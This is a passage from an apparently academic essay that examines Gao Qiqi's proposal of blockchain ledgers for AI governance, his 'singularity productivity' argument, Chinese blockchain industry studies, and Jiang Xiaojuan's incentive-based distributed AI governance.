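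A ledger of AI incidents could follow this pattern. Suppose that three AI developers, the regulators of three countries, two insurers and two universities each ran one node. No group could block an entry alone, since the largest would have three nodes. Approval would need at least three of the four groups, because the developers and regulators together would have only six nodes. This version of Gao's idea would spread power the most. It depends on the three regulators not taking orders from one another, and on the universities being able to refuse a request from their own government. Someone who already has power would also have to agree to give nodes to parties outside its control, and Gao's essay gives no reason to expect that.

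Dissatisfied members of a public chain can also leave and take a copy of the ledger with them. Chen and Yuan give the example of Ethereum, which split into two chains when its community disagreed, and they see such splits as a useful way to try out rival rules. Leaving is much less useful when the ledger's authority comes from a state. Citizens could copy a land register and run it under better rules, but the courts would keep using the official one.

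### Recording ownership and changing it

Control also bears on Gao and Zhang's claim that blockchain is a revolution in the relations of production. Those relations include who owns the means of production, which for AI are data, computing power and models. If one company owns 90% of the AI chips in a country and the government records all the chips in a ledger, the company will still own 90%. The record might help a government tax or break up the company, but it would be just as useful to the company in defending its property.

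Other Marxist writers on AI also emphasise ownership. Liu Haijun (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*, uses Marx's *Capital* and its manuscripts to argue that AI could give people more wealth and free time, but that under private ownership it brings unemployment and inequality. Liu's remedy is public ownership. Yuan Wei, in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Artificial Intelligence: To Rule or to Serve Human Beings?"), traces both the benefits and the risks of AI to its applications, which in turn depend on the mode of production. If this is right about AI, it is presumably also right about blockchain, and a ledger's effects would depend on the relations of production that Gao and Zhang expect it to revolutionise.

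I think the objection is mostly right, with two qualifications. First, a ledger can distribute the things that exist only on it. Bitcoin's rules, for example, decide who receives each new coin, and on some chains coins or tokens carry votes. Even there, Chen and Yuan observe, the founders of a blockchain community hold highly concentrated power at first, and it spreads only as more people acquire tokens. Second, a reliable record can make a vague claim enforceable. If the law gave people a right to payment for data used in training, a ledger could help them prove what they were owed, which they might otherwise be unable to do.

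Sharing data might even increase inequality in computing power. Suppose two firms receive the same public data, and one has a hundred times as many chips as the other. The firm with more chips can train bigger models and run more experiments, so equal access may leave it further ahead. Shan's argument about public ownership covers data, which is only one of the means of production.

### What happened in China

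China's blockchain industry offers some evidence about who tends to control blockchains. In *Chinese blockchain*, Hai and Klingler-Vidra (2022) examined all 197 blockchain companies that the business database Crunchbase listed in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen as of May 2022. They used software to search the companies' descriptions and website text for patterns in products, customers and business models.

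Beijing had 110 of the companies, or 56 per cent, compared with 53 in Shanghai and 34 in Shenzhen, the home of Tencent and Huawei. The Beijing companies mainly offered infrastructure and services to public customers in China. They won work through public procurement, fitted their plans to the state's, and accepted slow purchasing in return for steady clients. Shanghai's companies leaned towards finance and Shenzhen's towards cryptocurrency. Hai and Klingler-Vidra conclude that the industry was converging on the Beijing model, in which start-ups follow the central government's aims and treat the state as their target customer. They link this to bans on cryptocurrency and to policies motivated by national security. Some entrepreneurs whose plans didn't fit this model moved abroad, including a team from Shenzhen that set up a cryptocurrency-mining business in Quebec.

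The data are better evidence of Beijing's lead than of convergence, because they come from a single date and the study still classes the typical customers in Shanghai and Shenzhen as private. Company websites are also advertising, and a firm that hopes for government contracts has reason to present itself as useful to the government. That incentive is relevant to Gao's proposal, because a company that depends on state orders is unlikely to design a ledger that lets outsiders overrule the state.

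Hu continues the history into the AI boom. Her interpretive study traces how ideas about blockchain changed as officials, developers and investors used them. She draws on Michel Foucault's theory of government and the historian Michael Szonyi's work on how people in imperial China adapted to the state's demands. She finds that after the excitement faded, blockchain's promises of decentralisation and cryptographic trust returned in a centralised form, attached to large data infrastructures, computing power and the authority of algorithms. People who had built their careers on blockchain could present themselves as experts in making AI trustworthy.

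Hu's account is relevant to Gao's hope that blockchain would supply what AI lacks. In the history Hu describes, the language of trust passed from blockchain to AI, while control over data and computing power became more central. The account doesn't show how much power any particular ledger moved from one body to another.

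## The place of blockchain in Gao's wider account of AI

Blockchain appears in only two of the six chapter titles in Gao and Zhang's book, although according to its abstract the book is meant to explain where the intelligent revolution is heading "from the perspective of blockchain". Blockchain would be much more useful for some of the subjects in the other four chapters than for the rest.

### The rest of the book

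Risk is the part of Gao's account of AI most closely connected to blockchain, since Gao wants the ledger in the Study Times essay to deal with hackers and data leaks. The ledger would do little about a driverless car that misjudges a bend without outside interference, or about people who lose their jobs to machines that work as intended.

The book's chapter on risk also covers the building of an "intelligent society", which Gao and Zhang address separately in *Research on Intelligent Society Development and Governance 2024*. A Tsinghua University professor presented that work at a United Nations meeting on internet policy. The transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Launch of 2024 White Paper on Intelligent Society Governance* (2024), lists an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China among the guests.

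A ledger would be useful for global governance only after governments had agreed on something to record. If thirty governments promised to report every very large AI training run, each could keep a copy of all the reports, and none could change its own report later without the others noticing. But the ledger wouldn't give governments a reason to make the promise, and it wouldn't reveal a run that one of them had kept secret. Gao expects a lot from institutions, and in *从独占幻想到全球共享* he predicts that countries will reform global governance around the United Nations and gradually strengthen a form of global government.

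Blockchain is only loosely linked to "intelligent civilization". Gao wants smart contracts to respect basic human values, so somebody has to work out what those values require when machines deal with each other. But philosophers and social scientists could do this without a blockchain, and it would matter just as much for machines that never use one. The same chapter covers "intelligent social science", a subject Gao has apparently stayed involved in. Chen and Wu (2026) list a "GAO Qiqi" on the editorial board of *Reclaiming the Value of Deep Thinking*, a blue book on AI for the social sciences and humanities.

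According to Springer, the book argues for a new field called "algorithmic politics". This field is somewhat closer to the ledger proposal, because Gao's "digital trust" relies on an algorithm for a political task, authenticating records that people used to accept on an official's word. But the field could study many things other than ledgers. Algorithms that rank news or assess welfare claims have political effects even without a blockchain.

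### Singularity productivity

After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, Gao began to examine which countries would possess the most advanced AI. His 2024 article in the journal *Marxism Studies* (马克思主义研究) is about what he calls "singularity productivity" (奇点生产力). The name comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea of a technological singularity, a point at which AI combines with human intelligence and productivity rises sharply.

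Gao defines singularity productivity as a new productive force built on the wide use of AI. Earlier technologies extended what human workers could do, whereas AI can use algorithms, computing power and data to do the work of many people. Gao considers it close to "new quality productive forces", a phrase Xi Jinping introduced in September 2023, except that Xi's phrase covers all advanced technologies.

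The argument starts from the old division of labour in world trade, in which rich countries supplied capital and advanced technology and kept most of the profit, while poor countries supplied cheap labour. Gao argues that poor countries took part in a system that exploited them because they learned the technology by doing so. China began by processing materials for foreign companies, built up savings, and moved into more technical industries. AI could close this route. If a factory in a rich country can run on machines and a few senior engineers, its owners no longer need cheap workers abroad, and those workers' country loses its chance to learn.

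Gao believes that American elites want to keep this new force for themselves and their allies. He points to measures against foreign technology companies, limits on scientific exchange, and restrictions on Americans who work for foreign chip companies. He calls the outcome "hemispherisation" (半球化), because it would cut off an advanced half of the world from a poorer half.

The restrictions don't show that the United States wants to keep AI to itself, because a government can deny chips to a rival and still want its companies to sell AI services almost everywhere else, as American companies do. This weakens Gao's next claim, that a country that keeps AI production to itself also shuts out the consumers who would have bought the products.

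Gao draws on the Marxist geographer David Harvey to explain the crisis that would follow. In Harvey's account, capital accumulates and industrial profits fall. Credit and long-term investment delay the effects until there is a financial crisis. Capital then moves to poorer regions, which delays them further but makes the world economy more uneven. Gao argues that a closed American bloc would give up this last option. It would draw less wealth from the rest of the world just as machines put many of its own people out of work, so it would have less to spend to keep them satisfied. He therefore expects the general crisis of capitalism to break out first in the rich Western countries.

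Whether they would really have less to spend depends on how much AI adds to production. Take a country that produces 100 units, of which it owes 10 to unequal trade with poorer countries. Suppose it closes itself off and loses those 10, and AI then raises the rest by 30 per cent:

90 × 1.3 = 117

The country would have more to distribute than before. With a rise of only 5 per cent, it would have 94.5 units, and Gao's shortage would be real. The break-even point is a rise of about 11 per cent. Above that, a crisis could still occur if the owners of the machines kept nearly all of the gain, but its main cause would be distribution at home.

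Gao also supports this argument with an analogy to dissipative structures in physics, which are orderly patterns that last only while they exchange energy or matter with their surroundings. For example, a thin layer of liquid on a hot plate starts to circulate in regular cells once the bottom is sufficiently hotter than the top. Gao compares this to the world economy, in which differences in productivity make goods and labour move and the rich centre gets rid of its waste and social conflicts. He argues that within a club of equally advanced countries there would be no such differences, so the movement would stop.

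This is weak evidence, since rich countries trade a great deal with each other. The analogy also raises a problem for Gao's own remedy of sharing AI around the world. If sharing worked so well that every country became equally productive, the difference that is supposed to drive the circulation would disappear.

### Sharing AI instead of recording it

Gao wants China to master singularity productivity and then spread it to developing countries. He sees an obstacle in China's frequent practice of picking one company to lead a field. This avoids duplicated effort, but the chosen company may come to depend on state favours, and original ideas may suffer. Gao contrasts this with OpenAI, which made its breakthrough outside the established technology giants. If China can produce breakthroughs, he wants it to lead a new round of globalisation and replace the United States as the representative of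 the open society. He mentions the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links, as an example of this openness.

The 2024 article does not mention blockchain, even where Gao returns to Marx and writes that singularity productivity demands great changes in the relations of production. In the book's abstract, Gao and Zhang place blockchain in those relations. In the article, Gao instead puts the production and cooperation of free people at the core of the relations that match the new productivity. He also wants social security to help the many people who will lose their jobs.

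The absence of ledgers from the 2024 article does not show that Gao had given up on them. The article is about rivalry between states and the future of capitalism, so he had no particular need to discuss record-keeping there. The English edition of the book came out the same year, although it may reflect older views. The article also cannot show what part ledgers have played in Gao's thinking since then.

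The two remedies also deal with different harms. A ledger might help a patient whose medical file has leaked, but it wouldn't help a textile worker whose factory has closed because machines abroad are cheaper. Sharing AI might help the worker's country, though it would do nothing for the patient. It would also put intelligent machines in more places where hackers could attack them, which might increase the need for tracing.

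The two texts are harder to reconcile on the question of who leads. In the Study Times essay, Gao praises blockchain because it replaces a single bookkeeper with several. In the 2024 article, he gives the leading role to one country. China could in principle develop the technology while several countries jointly controlled its use, but Gao doesn't propose this. The texts' clearest common aim is to end dependence on Western technology, which meant blockchain platforms in 2019 and large AI models in 2024.

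Gao's puzzle about trade is a good test of the sharing plan. If poor countries rise by learning a technology, access alone will not be enough. A country that rents a Chinese model could improve its hospitals and still be unable to build its own model. It would be better off if China also handed over the model's files, trained local engineers and guaranteed computing time at a data centre.

A ledger could play a small part here. If China promised 50,000 hours of chip time a month to each of twenty countries, they could all hold copies of the usage record and check whether China had kept its promise. The record would show if China switched off the machines, but it could not prevent China from doing so.

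### Jiang on incentives

Gao's ledger would need the cooperation of companies that may prefer to keep their records private. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives much more attention than Gao does to why companies would cooperate. Jiang observes that governments, companies and other bodies issued more than 200 sets of AI principles and frameworks between 2016 and June 2022, but that putting them into practice has been slow. The European Union's AI Act took three years and four months to go from draft to law in force, and ChatGPT's release during that time upset the assumptions behind the Act.

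Jiang's alternative, distributed AI governance, would link many voluntary communities into a network. Jiang calls it decentralised, the word Gao rejects for blockchain. But a network of self-governing groups has many centres, so Gao's own term would fit it quite well.

The two also agree that technology can replace some of the trust people place in a central institution, and that the law should punish serious abuse severely. For most uses of AI, Jiang thinks punishment matters more than prevention, because banning a tool to stop its misuse would also stop its good uses. Jiang makes exceptions for military and financial uses, which call for stricter prevention.

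Blockchain is much less important to Jiang than to Gao. Jiang treats it as one of several tools for building trust, alongside big data and AI itself, and smart contracts as one way to automate the rules. A group could adopt a common safety test without keeping a shared ledger. Different groups could also have different rules, whereas everyone on Gao's ledger would have to agree on a common record.

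Jiang mainly adds a fuller account of why companies would take part. Reputation and market pressure are strong because users can move to a competitor with a few clicks. Professional bodies write standards that companies follow. Companies that operate abroad want safety certificates that several countries will accept.

The most detailed example concerns Yuanbao, an AI assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. Around the end of February 2025, new terms of use gave Tencent permanent, irrevocable and free rights to whatever people uploaded or generated. Users objected, and some called for a boycott. Between 1 and 5 March, Tencent revised the terms three times, apologised, and promised not to use the content to improve its models unless users opted in. Jiang notes that the government said nothing throughout.

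This was an easy case for public pressure, however, because anyone could read the terms and the problem with them was obvious. Users would rarely see a security failure in a company's internal tests, so the company could hide it to protect its reputation. Jiang accepts that developers may be the only people who know how their algorithms work, and therefore wants the law to require transparency.

The same problem would affect a voluntary ledger of AI incidents. Let G be the yearly profit a developer gains from customers who trust members of the ledger, and C the yearly cost of membership. Let p be the chance each year that the ledger exposes a failure the developer could otherwise have hidden, and L the loss from that exposure. If only money matters, the developer will join when

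G > C + pL

Suppose G is 10 million yuan, C is 2 million and L is 200 million. For a developer with a 1 per cent chance of exposure, the right-hand side is 2 + 2 = 4 million, so it joins. For a developer with a 5 per cent chance, the right-hand side is 2 + 10 = 12 million, so it stays out. The ledger would therefore miss the developer that most needs watching.

Large customers could change this by refusing to buy from developers outside the ledger. If that raised the gain from membership above 12 million yuan, the riskier developer would join too. A yearly fine of more than 2 million yuan for staying out would have the same effect, but only a public authority could impose it.

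In Jiang's proposal, public authority would have to support people who lose their jobs to AI, as well as deal with serious harms. Jiang doubts that AI will create enough new jobs to replace the old ones, and argues that everyone deserves a share of the gains because AI was built on data and knowledge from the whole of society. In 2024 Gao drew on Marx to reach a similar conclusion about social security, and he gave blockchain no role in funding it.
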